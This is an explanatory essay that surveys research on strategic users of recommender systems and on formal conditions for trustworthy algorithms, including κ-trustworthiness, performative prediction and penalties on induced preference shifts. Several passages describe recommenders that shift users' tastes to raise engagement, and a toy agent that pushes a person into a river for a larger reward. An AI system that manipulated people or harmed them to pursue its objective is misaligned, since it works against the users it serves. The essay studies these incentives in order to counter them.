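People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which could explain why participants gave more likes after hearing that likes mattered. It explains less well why likes fell in the group told about listening time, since that group's instructions did not mention likes. Expecting recommendations also led people to use the player's other buttons more, though no instructions mentioned those buttons.

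Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that learning that likes matter had more effect on participants who expected recommendations. This fits the theory less well, since the effect should have been larger for them if people use likes to steer their recommendations. Participants who expected no recommendations may have been following habits from Spotify. Or they may have wanted to help the researchers learn about their tastes, in which case they adapted to the algorithm without trying to benefit from it.

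Other evidence suggests that people do respond to what they stand to gain. People who used music recommendation platforms more than once a week gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, while those who used them less gave only 1.5 more. Participants over 35 reacted about as strongly as younger ones, whom the researchers had expected to be more strategic, though the older group relied more on likes and less on fast skips.

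Because the songs were random, the experiment could not test whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations. It also measured average effects, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 657 participants behaved strategically.

### What people say they do

After the listening sessions, 53% of participants said they had definitely or probably changed how they interacted with the songs from one session to another. Participants were 23 percentage points more likely to report a change if they had been told that the algorithm tracked likes, and 16 points more likely if told that it tracked listening time. Some participants who were given no information and promised no recommendations also reported a change, perhaps because they had become used to the player.

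The researchers also asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to the algorithms they used in everyday life, or to hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

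One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved punk and wanted to hear similar bands. Another would leave a playlist of one genre running for a day or two. Some browsed in private mode or kept several YouTube accounts. One liked and disliked things almost at random, and subscribed to dozens of channels, so that YouTube would not "pigeonhole" them. Another searched Google for products they wanted to see advertised.

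*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users, conducted in December 2022 and January 2023. About 60% said they did things to influence their future feed. One pressed "like" on animal videos they did not enjoy whenever the feed became too dark. Another watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end, interested or not, and carefully skipped the "wrong" ones.

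About 30% of participants said they would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that did not affect recommendations. Some would watch videos they otherwise avoided because they might "clog" their feed. Others wanted to watch embarrassing videos without leaving a record, which is more about privacy than strategy. The sample was small and older than TikTok's typical audience.

Some people also try to influence what others see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed certain accounts and shared their videos. They did this partly to make their own feeds fit their identities, and partly to resist the suppression of marginalised identities in other people's feeds.

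When the work platform Uber changed its algorithm, drivers changed which rides they accepted and cancelled. Cen and colleagues give the example of a driver who cancels low-paying rides that she would once have accepted, because she has learned that the algorithm does not penalise cancellations. Her behaviour depends on the algorithm, so it violates the exogeneity assumption. But she may simply be responding to the lack of a penalty, rather than trying to teach Uber anything about herself.

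*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) suggests that most users behave non-strategically and that strategic behaviour, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". The music-player experiment is strong evidence that the behaviour exists, but it could still be limited in everyday use, where nobody explains to users what the algorithm tracks and most people are thinking about other things.

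### Users with minority tastes

Strategic behaviour may burden some users much more than others. Haupt and colleagues show this with a model in which the platform and its users have exactly the same goal. The platform first shows a new user a variety of content, then bases its later recommendations on what she watched.

Suppose a minority of users love birdwatching videos, the majority love football videos, and nearly everybody likes pop music. A birdwatcher enjoys 90% of the pop videos and 90% of the birdwatching videos, and she cares twice as much about her later recommendations as about the trial period. For a minority of a certain size, the model has an equilibrium in which she watches every birdwatching video, including those that bore her, and no pop videos. In this equilibrium, members of the majority watch only what they like.

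She avoids pop because the platform might show her no birdwatching videos during the trial period. In that case, it will classify her as a football fan if she has watched some pop, but as a birdwatcher if she has watched nothing. She therefore gives up content she enjoys and behaves more stereotypically than her real tastes. Similarly, participants in the TikTok survey said they interacted with videos they did not love in order to see more of the same type.

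When birdwatchers all watch every birdwatching video, they also make it harder for one another to skip any, because the platform then treats a user who skips a few as less likely to be a birdwatcher. Each would do at least as well if the others behaved honestly. If the platform recommended pop to everyone, nobody would have a reason to pretend, and users would enjoy 90% of what they saw.

Honest behaviour does not always protect minorities either. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a recommender that explores little and keeps only the main patterns in its data. If everyone behaves truthfully, the majority get their favourite items, while the minority get popular items they do not like. A minority user may have little chance of correcting this alone. The paper therefore considers collective action, in which majority users give high ratings to items that the minority prefers, and finds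 conditions under which this helps some users without harming others.

### Is strategic behaviour a sign of distrust?

Cen and colleagues interpret strategic behaviour as a sign that users do not trust a platform to look after their interests, which leads to their definition of κ-trustworthiness. The interpretation is reasonable for the film platform, where the user would be worse off if she left everything to the algorithm. But distrust can mean doubting the other party's competence or its willingness to help, and we cannot tell which from strategic behaviour alone.

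Suppose a woman once praised a scented candle and has received one from her aunt every Christmas since. When she gets one she really likes, she may hide her delight for fear of getting ten more. She doesn't doubt her aunt's goodwill, but she thinks her aunt draws the wrong conclusions. The user who ignores her two comedies is in a similar position. The platform earns more when she sees films she likes, so it has a reason to please her, but it has no user model for someone with her tastes.

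Cen and colleagues give three reasons why users might behave strategically. The first is misspecification, as with the films. The second is that the platform cannot observe something important that changes over time, such as whether a shopper wants everyday clothes or an outfit for a wedding. Even a completely loyal operator could have both of these problems. The third is that the algorithm chooses items in a way that is bad for people who respond honestly, for example by showing them many similar videos after one click. This may be poor design, or the operator may want it because it keeps people watching.

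Some strategic behaviour even depends on confidence in the platform. The participant who gave the Blink-182 song a thumbs-up expected the algorithm to respond with better punk. People who thought the platform ignored their feedback, or used it against them, would have no reason to do this.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore a recommendation on purpose to keep their opinions from shifting too far, rather than to improve their recommendations. Such a user might skip a political video that she finds persuasive. In the platform's data, she would look the same as someone who was bored by the video or who enjoyed it but did not want more.

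The absence of strategic behaviour is not good evidence of trust either. Schwab's robo-adviser clients had no reason to outwit the software, because they did not know what the cash in their portfolios was costing them. Other users may suspect a problem but find it too much trouble to act. A chatbot user may have nothing to gain from giving strategic feedback, since it may only affect a later version that other people use.

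An operator could run a version of the music-player experiment on its own users by giving each group a different description of what the algorithm tracks, while choosing items in the same way for everyone. If the groups behaved differently, the operator would know that it could not treat clicks as a simple record of what users like. But it would not know whether users thought the system was badly informed or working against them.

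## κ-trustworthiness: a formal condition on an algorithm's effect on its users

A user who skips videos she enjoys, or keeps a spare account, does this work because she expects worse service without it. Cen and colleagues base their definition of a trustworthy platform on this observation. Under this definition, users should gain nothing by trying to steer the algorithm, and they should do well enough when they don't try. Cen (2024), in *Paths to AI Accountability*, explains the first requirement as the user trusting the platform to look out for her interests so that she does not have to.

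### The definition

The definition uses the repeated game between a user and a platform. Let q stand for a way of behaving, that is, how the user responds to each item she might see. If she keeps to q, the platform's belief about her eventually settles, possibly on any of several beliefs. Let W(q) be her long-run payoff under whichever of them is worst for her:

W(q) = min Ū(p^μ, q), over every belief μ that the platform could settle on.

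Here p^μ is the mix of items that the algorithm shows when its belief is μ, and Ū is the user's average payoff per item, minus the cost of any effort she puts into behaving strategically. Write q⁰ for naive behaviour and q* for the best strategic behaviour. The platform is κ-trustworthy if

1. W(q*) ≤ W(q⁰), and
2. W(q⁰) ≥ κ.

The no-gain clause (first line) requires that the user's best strategic behaviour bring her no higher a payoff than naive behaviour does. The minimum-payoff clause (second line) requires that naive behaviour bring her a payoff of at least κ.

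The "≤" in the no-gain clause is a little misleading. Because q* is by definition the behaviour with the highest W, W(q*) cannot be lower than W(q⁰), so the clause holds only when the two are equal. A platform that is 0.6-trustworthy is also 0.5-trustworthy, so the useful figure is the highest κ it reaches, which is W(q⁰).

The minimum-payoff clause was a later addition to the definition. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2022) and *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trustworthy Data-Driven Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), a conference talk from October 2023, each had only a version of the no-gain clause. Both also called the resulting condition "trust", although it concerns what the platform does to the user, not what she thinks of the platform.

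### Two ideas from auctions

Both clauses are related to conditions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. A set of rules is incentive compatible if everyone does best by acting on their true preferences. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to a woman. If her highest rival bids $40, she wins the lamp for $40 by bidding her true value of $50. Bidding $45 would not make it cheaper, and bidding $35 would lose it. If the rival bids $60, she could win only by paying $10 more than the lamp is worth to her. She therefore has no reason to bid anything but $50.

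The rules are individually rational if nobody expects to do worse by taking part than by staying away. The lamp auction is also individually rational, because an honest bidder never pays more than the lamp is worth to her.

Cen and colleagues describe the no-gain clause as an adaptation of incentive compatibility, and say that the minimum-payoff clause "echoes" individual rationality. The parallel seems inexact, because κ need not equal what the user would get by leaving. They interpret κ as the payoff below which the user stops trusting the platform, though she may keep using it. A commuter might distrust a ride-matching app and still book with it because the last bus has gone.

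The no-gain clause is not enough by itself. Cen and colleagues imagine a version of YouTube that recommends only videos everyone dislikes. A naive user ignores them all, and a strategic user can do no better, so the feed passes. It fails the minimum-payoff clause for any κ above zero. (Ignoring a video is worth exactly zero, so this dreadful feed is, strictly speaking, 0-trustworthy.)

Calibration is a close parallel from research on forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) uses calibration as its standard for trustworthy predictions, and reviews results showing that people who act on calibrated forecasts as if they were true lose very little in the long run. They don't need to second-guess the forecaster, much as users of a platform that meets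 the no-gain clause don't need to outwit it. Calibration also has a similar weakness, in that a calibrated forecast can be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Four film platforms

The user who likes eight of ten horror films and two of ten comedies can serve as a test. The table gives her payoff on each of four platforms, per film shown and not counting effort.

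| How the platform chooses films | Honest clicking | Best strategic clicking | Highest κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three user models, none of which fits her | 0.5 | 0.78 | Fails the no-gain clause |
| The same, plus a model of her exact taste | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| All twenty films at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the ten films she dislikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original platform fails because selective clicking serves her better than honest clicking. Once the platform has a user model that matches her, honest clicks lead it to the ten films she likes. She still gets slightly less than 1, because the platform picks 5% of films at random and she dislikes half of those. No other behaviour could bring her more, so the platform meets the condition for κ up to 0.975.

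That fix works for one user, but twenty films allow 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of likes and dislikes. A platform that added a separate model for each would soon run out of space. Real systems estimate tastes in more compact ways, but any such simplification describes some people badly.

The random platform is more troubling. It learns nothing from her clicks, so she has no reason to manipulate them, and it counts as 0.5-trustworthy. The original platform is not trustworthy at any level, yet she prefers it because a little selective clicking there gets her 0.78.

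When the operator added the "occasional viewer" model, something similar happened to the fussier user, who likes only six of the films. The platform passed the no-gain clause, but her payoff fell from 0.5 to 0.3. Passing the clause is therefore no improvement unless κ is high enough.

### Three ways to fail

Cen and colleagues trace failures to three sources. One is misspecification, which is what goes wrong on the original film platform.

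Another is a hidden state that changes over time. The 2022 paper by Cen and colleagues describes a user who is sometimes in the mood for pure comedy and sometimes for serious drama, but never for a mixture. Watching a film that suits her mood is worth ½ to her, watching any other film is worth −½, and ignoring a film is worth 0. Suppose the two moods are equally common and the platform represents her taste as a single point on a scale from comedy to drama. If she behaves honestly, the platform puts her in the middle and recommends comedy-dramas, which she ignores in either mood, so she gets 0. If she watches only comedies and stays away when she wants drama, she gets ½ in one mood and 0 in the other, or ¼ on average. A platform that knew her mood could give her ½ every time.

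The remaining source is an algorithm that works against the user's payoff, which can happen even when the platform's model of her is perfect. Suppose a ride is worth $20 to a rider, and the app quotes $18 to people who accept the first fare they see and $12 to people who hesitate. If she accepts every fare worth paying, the app correctly classifies her as not price-sensitive, and she gains $2 per ride. If she turns down $18 fares for a few weeks, the app starts to quote $12, and she gains $8 per ride. A better user model would not help her, because the company uses what it knows about her to charge her more.

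An algorithm can also conflict with a user's interests without anyone intending it. In another version of the two-mood example, the platform recommends films close to its current estimate of the user's taste and updates the estimate from what she watches. The estimate drifts towards one end of the scale, and the platform then caters to only one of her moods. Her best strategy is to open the app only when she is in that mood.

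The 2022 paper has one more example that the later definition does not quite cover. A Facebook user wants to keep a personal attribute, such as her height, private. If she behaves honestly, the platform infers it, which lowers her payoff. So she skips posts that might reveal it, and all her recommendations get worse. The platform could restore honest behaviour by showing her only items that reveal nothing about the attribute, though this would leave the platform somewhat worse off in the short run.

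This example works because the 2022 model lets the user's payoff depend on what the platform has learned about her. In the 2023 model, her payoff depends only on the items she sees and how she responds. If a platform inferred her height and sold it to an insurer without changing her feed, W would stay the same. Cen and colleagues mention privacy protection as another factor in trustworthiness, but to include it they would have to put the privacy harm back into the payoff function.

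### Five elements of trust

Cen and colleagues check the definition against five common elements of trust, which they take from Hardin, the psychologist Roderick Kramer and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum:

- The trusted party takes some of my interests into account, though our interests need not be the same.
- I trust you if I expect to gain from dealing with you, and distrust you if I expect to lose unless I behave strategically.
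- Trust depends on who the two parties are.
- Trust matters mainly when we will meet again, and I trust you only if I believe that you value our relationship.
- Trust makes me vulnerable, because you can affect my interests.

The definition closely fits the elements about gains and about who the parties are, because its two clauses concern gains and losses and W is specific to one user. The original film platform fails the woman with mixed tastes, but it is 0.975-trustworthy towards someone who likes all ten horror films and no comedies. A platform therefore has a separate result for each user, and averaging these results could hide the users the platform fails.

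The formal condition captures vulnerability less well. A user's payoff depends on what the platform shows her, but in the film example a naive user can always ignore a bad film and get 0, so the worst that can happen is that she misses something better. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice about a mole is more seriously vulnerable, and the payoffs would have to include large losses to reflect this.

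The elements about interests and relationships fit least well. The platform's own payoff, V, appears in neither clause, so a platform that served the user well by luck would pass, whereas Hardin requires it to have a reason to do so. Cen and colleagues point out that platforms usually depend on users' continued participation and data, but this is an observation about the industry, and they accept that some platforms have little to gain from being trusted. The model also assumes that the platform commits to one algorithm. An app may be 0.9-trustworthy today and be sold next month to an owner who doubles the fares. The definition describes how an algorithm treats a user, but judging whether the operator will keep it that way requires something like encapsulated interest.

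### A good payoff from a conflicted adviser

A platform can be κ-trustworthy while its operator breaches the duty of loyalty. Suppose a robo-adviser recommends Fund B because the fund's manager pays the operator a secret commission. Fund B is also the best fund for one client, and she could not have got a better recommendation by answering the sign-up questions differently. The robo-adviser meets the no-gain clause, and the minimum-payoff clause for any κ up to what Fund B earns her. Under the traditional rule, an operator with an adviser's duties would still have to hand over the commission.

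Someone can also be loyal and still fail the no-gain clause. The aunt with the scented candles is entirely loyal, but her niece does better by hiding her delight.

The duty of loyalty applies to the reasons behind a decision, while κ-trustworthiness applies to its results. The adviser's client could not detect the effect of the fees from her returns, and W(q⁰) would be just as hard for her to estimate. If the results were easy to see, a user might care only about those.

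### Who sets κ?

Cen and colleagues leave κ open, and whether an algorithm passes can depend on the value chosen. If no way of answering Schwab's questions would have reduced the cash in a client's portfolio, the robo-adviser would have passed the no-gain clause. With κ set at zero return, it would also have passed the minimum-payoff clause in any period when the portfolio grew. It would have failed that clause with κ set at what the same portfolio would have earned with less cash. An operator that chooses its own κ can therefore choose one that it already meets.

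Nobody may need to set κ if users can compare platforms by the highest κ each one reaches. Cen and colleagues suggest that users may spend more time on a platform with a higher κ, or switch to it. This is reasonable in a city with six ride-matching apps, provided that riders can tell which app serves them best. It is much less reassuring where one app dominates, because the alternative may be a long walk, and any κ based on what riders would get by leaving will be very low. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) cites a result by Jagadeesan and colleagues that even competition between platforms that learn from data need not align with what is good for users.

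A more useful benchmark for an operator changing its algorithm would be to set κ at whatever strategic users were already getting. In the film example, the user got 0.78 from the original platform by clicking selectively, so a new version should give her at least 0.78 for clicking honestly. The random feed fails this test, as would the "occasional viewer" model, while the platform with a model of her taste passes. The benchmark does not show whether the original platform was bad for everyone from the start.

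### Making it harder to steer

W includes the cost of effort, so an operator can meet the no-gain clause by raising that cost. If λ, the weight the film user puts on effort, rises above 56, she gives up her strategy and clicks honestly. The platform is then 0.5-trustworthy, though it has not improved. An operator could raise the cost by banning second accounts, recording what people watch in private mode, or repeatedly changing which signals the platform uses.

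Cen and colleagues recommend reducing what users gain from strategic behaviour, and contrast this with putting barriers in its way, as many strategy-proof mechanisms do. But their definition treats the two alike unless its minimum-payoff clause separates them. A platform that only adds barriers leaves W(q⁰) at 0.5, so the clause excludes it only if κ is above 0.5, which depends on whoever sets κ.

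A better reply might be to amend the no-gain clause by calculating W(q*) with λ set to zero. The gap between 0.78 and 0.5 would then remain however many obstacles the operator added. But hardly any real platform would pass, because a user with unlimited patience can nearly always gain a little through some elaborate scheme. Reporting the size of the gap would be more informative than asking whether it is exactly zero.

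### What users know and what they believe

The strategic user in the definition knows exactly how the algorithm works. Real users guess, and they can be wrong in both directions.

Some users will not notice that they could gain by behaving strategically. If the film user never realises that her two comedies are making her feed worse, she will click honestly on a platform that fails the no-gain clause. The operator will see no strategic behaviour and may conclude that nothing is wrong. *Trust or Check?* (2026) finds something similar in a model where monitoring an AI developer takes resources and users show trust by monitoring less. In one of the model's stable long-run outcomes, the developer supplies unsafe systems and users still adopt them widely.

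Other users will see a threat that does not exist. Cen quotes a user who opens certain news stories in an untracked browser for fear that Google News will "bombard" them with similar articles. If Google News would not have done so, the precaution is unnecessary.

Neither mistake counts against the definition as an account of trustworthiness. The user's perfect knowledge is even an advantage, because a platform that passes against the best-informed user does not rely on anyone's ignorance. But the mistakes weaken the main benefit that Cen and colleagues promise to operators. They argue that a trustworthy platform collects reliable data because its users behave naively. Users behave naively if they believe they have nothing to gain from doing otherwise, so reliable data also depend on perceived trustworthiness.

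Cen and colleagues leave perception, reputation, credibility and virtue for future work, and say that this brings them closer to Hardin. This is only partly right, because Hardin treats trust itself as a belief, so an account of trust cannot leave out perception.

The condition does, however, have an advantage as a definition of trustworthiness. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that as AI companies gain users, they have an incentive to maximise cues of trustworthiness instead of trustworthiness itself. A warmer tone might raise a chatbot's trust scores, but it would not raise κ unless users were better off for it. An operator that wants good data needs a platform that meets the condition and users who have some way of knowing that it does.

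### Users who act together

The definition considers one user changing her behaviour alone, which is also how *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* describes the model by Cen and colleagues. The paper studies what happens when users also influence one another's recommendations. In a survey of 100 people who use recommendation platforms, 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds.

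A book site may pass the no-gain clause for every reader of niche novels even if it recommends them only bestsellers, as long as no single reader can change this. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* simulates a collective remedy with Goodreads data. In the simulation, 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books add one of ten niche books to their records, along with other books by niche authors. A language model trained on the altered data gives much better recommendations to the readers who wanted those books, and its overall accuracy hardly changes.

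In the theory behind the simulation, such a campaign can also benefit the platform, even if the platform's only goal is engagement. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* argues that a new design that removes users' incentive to misrepresent their tastes does not necessarily make the platform better off, even though that incentive looks like a flaw in mechanism design terms. An operator that treated every departure from honest behaviour as a defect might therefore eliminate something that was helping both users and the platform.

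Cen and colleagues could reply that the site served the niche readers poorly before the campaign, which the minimum-payoff clause would show if someone calculated W(q⁰) for them separately. They could also accept the campaign as evidence for their view, since these readers would not need to organise if the site served them properly. Both replies seem right, but they make the no-gain clause look more like a way to detect problems that need investigating than a goal in itself.

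### When the payoff counts compulsive use

The most serious difficulty is with the payoff function. In the earlier example, a woman's feed keeps her watching until 2 a.m. If each hour before midnight is worth 1 to her and each hour after midnight is worth −2, mostly because the next morning is miserable, then watching from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. gives her a true payoff of 2 − 4 = −2.

An operator that measures a user's payoff in hours watched will record 4 and report a favorable κ. Cen and colleagues can easily answer this, because U is supposed to represent how well the interaction serves the user, and hours watched are the wrong measure of that.

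Correcting the number does not solve the problem, because a naive user in the model always does whatever maximises U at that moment. If U includes the miserable morning, the naive user turns the feed off at midnight and gets 2. The definition would then approve the feed because the modelled user stops when she should, even though the real woman is still awake. If U includes only what she enjoys at the time, the naive user does keep watching, but her payoff leaves out the harm, so the definition would still approve the feed.

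Cen and colleagues note that such inconsistent preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic behaviour, and treat them as a separate subject. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) cites their work and studies the two together. In Shirali's model, a rational part of the user decides whether to start watching something, an impulsive part decides how long to continue, and the algorithm maximises viewing time.

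Suppose a tempting video keeps a user watching for 30 minutes and a useful one for 10. If she always accepts what the algorithm offers, it will offer tempting videos. Useful videos become the better choice for the algorithm only if she accepts tempting ones less than a third of the time, because at one third they would also average 10 minutes per offer. Each time she refuses, she loses the small benefit the video would have brought. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective, and the foresight needed can be considerable.

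This suggests repairing the definition by replacing the ideal naive user's behavior with what people actually do when they are not trying to steer the algorithm, and valuing that behavior by what is good for them. The midnight feed would then get −2 and fail for any κ above −2. It would also fail the no-gain clause if the user could do better by refusing most of the tempting videos. But the repaired definition needs a measure of what is good for her that does not come from her viewing record, and the operator has little other data.

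## Other formal conditions: preference change, loyalty and monitoring

Other researchers have looked for a measure of what is good for users, or for a condition that doesn't require such a measure. Few of them set out to define trustworthiness, but most of their conditions capture part of what people mean by it.

### Models of how people respond

Pupils from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school could use the number of books to decide whom to admit. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody will read. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game. The school publishes a rule f that accepts an applicant (+1) or rejects her (−1). An applicant with features x can then change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), and she picks the y that maximises

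f(y) − c(x, y).

An applicant's payoff is 2 higher if she is accepted than if she is rejected, so she changes her features if this gets her accepted and the change itself lowers her payoff by less than 2. The school's payoff is the share of applicants whose classification is correct for their original features.

Suppose pupils do well if their homes originally had at least 81 books, and each extra book costs 0.02. Admission is worth 1 to a family and rejection −1. If the school sets the bar at 81, a family with no books can reach it for 1.62, so everyone gets in. If the school sets the bar at 180, it makes no mistakes. A family with 81 books buys the 99 it lacks for 1.98, while a family with 80 would have to pay 2 and doesn't. But the payoff for the family with 81 books is then −0.98, barely better than the −1 from rejection. The school would also reject a family with 100 books that bought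 none, even though its child would do well. The rule is ideal for the school but fails the no-gain clause of κ-trustworthiness.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict, a class that includes strategic classification. Let θ stand for a predictor's settings and D(θ) for the data that people generate once the operator deploys it. The predictor is performatively stable if no other settings would have a lower average error on D(θ), so retraining would leave it unchanged. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the framework assumes that people's responses change smoothly, rather than modelling what each person wants.

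Suppose a feed predicts the probability θ that a user will finish a football video, and shows her more football when θ is high. She grows fonder of what she sees, so the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5θ. If the operator starts by predicting 20%, she finishes 30% of the videos. When it retrains and predicts 30%, she finishes 35%. With further retraining, the prediction and the true probability both settle at 40%. The prediction is then correct, partly because the feed has changed her preferences.

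The operator can reduce its errors further by predicting 0 and showing her almost no football. The average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20, because a user who abandons most football videos is easier to predict than one who finishes 40% of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call these two ways of predicting well "learning" and "steering". They also review performative power, a measure of how far a platform can steer people.

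Neither framework requires the designer to serve the people the predictions are about. Helping those people can even make a prediction less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict an illness partly to prevent it, and when they do prevent it, the prediction turns out to be wrong.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learning algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero, a broad class, converge to performative stability. An operator may therefore reach a stable point by retraining with such an algorithm, whether or not its users benefit. In strategic classification, *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) makes welfare an explicit goal.

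### When people watch more than they want

A well-meaning operator can harm its users if it judges their happiness by how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such an operator to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

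In their model, the user has an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the impulsive part carries on to the next with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. If it doesn't, the reflective part decides whether to stay. The reflective part gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs the user W, the value of what she could have done with the time. Her expected session length T and expected net value S are

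T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

The first term in each line covers the items she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches because she can't stop. She knows roughly how her visits go and stays away altogether if S would be negative.

Let W = 1, v = 1.6 and q = 0.8. If the content is not moreish at all (p = 0), she watches 5 items and gets a net value of 3. If p rises to 0.5, she watches 6 items and her net value falls to 2. At p = 0.75 she watches 8 items and her net value is zero, and if p rises any further she quits. An operator that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user's net value reaches zero.

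Suppose the operator instead leaves p at zero and finds content that holds her interest longer, raising q to 0.875. She again watches 8 items, but now gets 4.8. The average session length is the same as in the case where she got nothing, so the operator can't use it to tell the two cases apart.

Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. If v rises with p, say as 1.6 + 0.8p, her net value is highest when p is 0.5, where she gets 4 instead of 3. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.87, where her net value is zero again.

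The model suggests that a trustworthy operator would maximise S rather than T, giving people what they would choose on reflection. This explains what is wrong with the feed that keeps a woman up past midnight. The standard works less well when what a person wants on reflection is harmful. Someone with an eating disorder may decide, after careful thought, that she wants more videos about extreme dieting, and under the model those videos would count as valuable to her.

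Shirali's 2025 model divides the user similarly. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out changes of taste, so what the user watches today does not affect what she will enjoy tomorrow.

### Penalising changes in preference

Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so an algorithm trained to maximise long-run engagement has an incentive to change people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that operators should predict these changes before they deploy a recommender, and train it to avoid the suspicious ones.

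They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to her, written uₜ·xₜ. An ordinary recommender maximises this value over time, so it can score well by replacing her preferences and then satisfying the new ones. The penalised version maximises

uₜ·xₜ + ν₁(u₀·xₜ) + ν₂(uₜʳⁿᵈ·xₜ).

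u₀ stands for the preferences she started with, and uₜʳⁿᵈ for those she would have by now if the platform had shown her items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much these count. A recommendation therefore has to suit her initial preferences and those she might have developed, as well as her current ones.

Suppose a feed can shift a user's preference from documentaries to outrage clips. After the shift, she would value an outrage clip at 0.9, compared with 0.3 when she joined and 0.4 after the same time on a random feed. If the feed had stuck to documentaries, she would value one at 0.8, the same as when she joined, compared with 0.7 after a random feed. Outrage scores higher under the ordinary objective, which counts only her current values, by 0.9 to 0.8. The penalised objective also counts the other two values, and with equal weights documentaries score higher, by 2.3 to 1.6.

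Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The ordinary long-run recommender scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their random-feed preferences. The penalised recommender scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 on the same three measures. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but an operator might disagree, since the score by current preferences fell by 30%.

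Those recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users. A real operator would have to learn a model of its users from past data, and a penalised recommender trained on such a model did almost as well, with a total of 15.5 instead of 16.1. The learned model overestimated the total score of the ordinary recommender trained the same way, giving 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4, but its estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly. The researchers chose a setting in which the recommender had an incentive to manipulate users, so the results don't show how often this happens on real platforms.

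The penalty applies to welcome changes too. If a feed introduces a man to opera and he comes to love it, opera recommendations will still score badly under his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will penalise some harmless recommenders. Failing to penalise a harmful one seems more serious. For example, a man who already liked gambling videos when he joined can keep receiving them, because they suit all three sets of preferences.

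### Removing the reason to change the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to change its users without forbidding all change. Similarly, few people would object if a friend unintentionally changed their taste by sharing music she loves, but they would object if she had set out to make them dependent on her recommendations.

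Their method starts with a diagram of causes. A recommendation can lead to a click directly, or it can change the user's preferences and so lead to more clicks later. A system trained on total clicks has an incentive to use both routes. The operator can close the second by calculating the reward as if the user's preferences had developed independently of the recommendation. If a is the recommendation, ā is some default, and Z stands for her preferences, the system maximises

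U(a, Z under ā) instead of U(a, Z under a).

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns it 1. The short path would earn it 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The modified agent evaluates each plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If it knocks the person in by accident, however, it takes the short path. (The example includes no option of helping them out.)

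This formal condition is the closest to the philosophers' idea that trustworthiness depends on motives. Its matching weakness is that harm can occur without any incentive to cause it. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed changes in users' preferences but did not stop them, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and accurate recommenders changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often.

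Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability. This could fail, they write, if the content that most interests a person, given her present views, would also radicalise her. A feed would then show it to her even if it had no incentive to radicalise anyone.

### What would a user's natural preferences be?

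Both approaches compare the user with what she would have been like without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare her with a person who could consider everything available and choose freely. No such person exists, so they use a random feed as an approximation.

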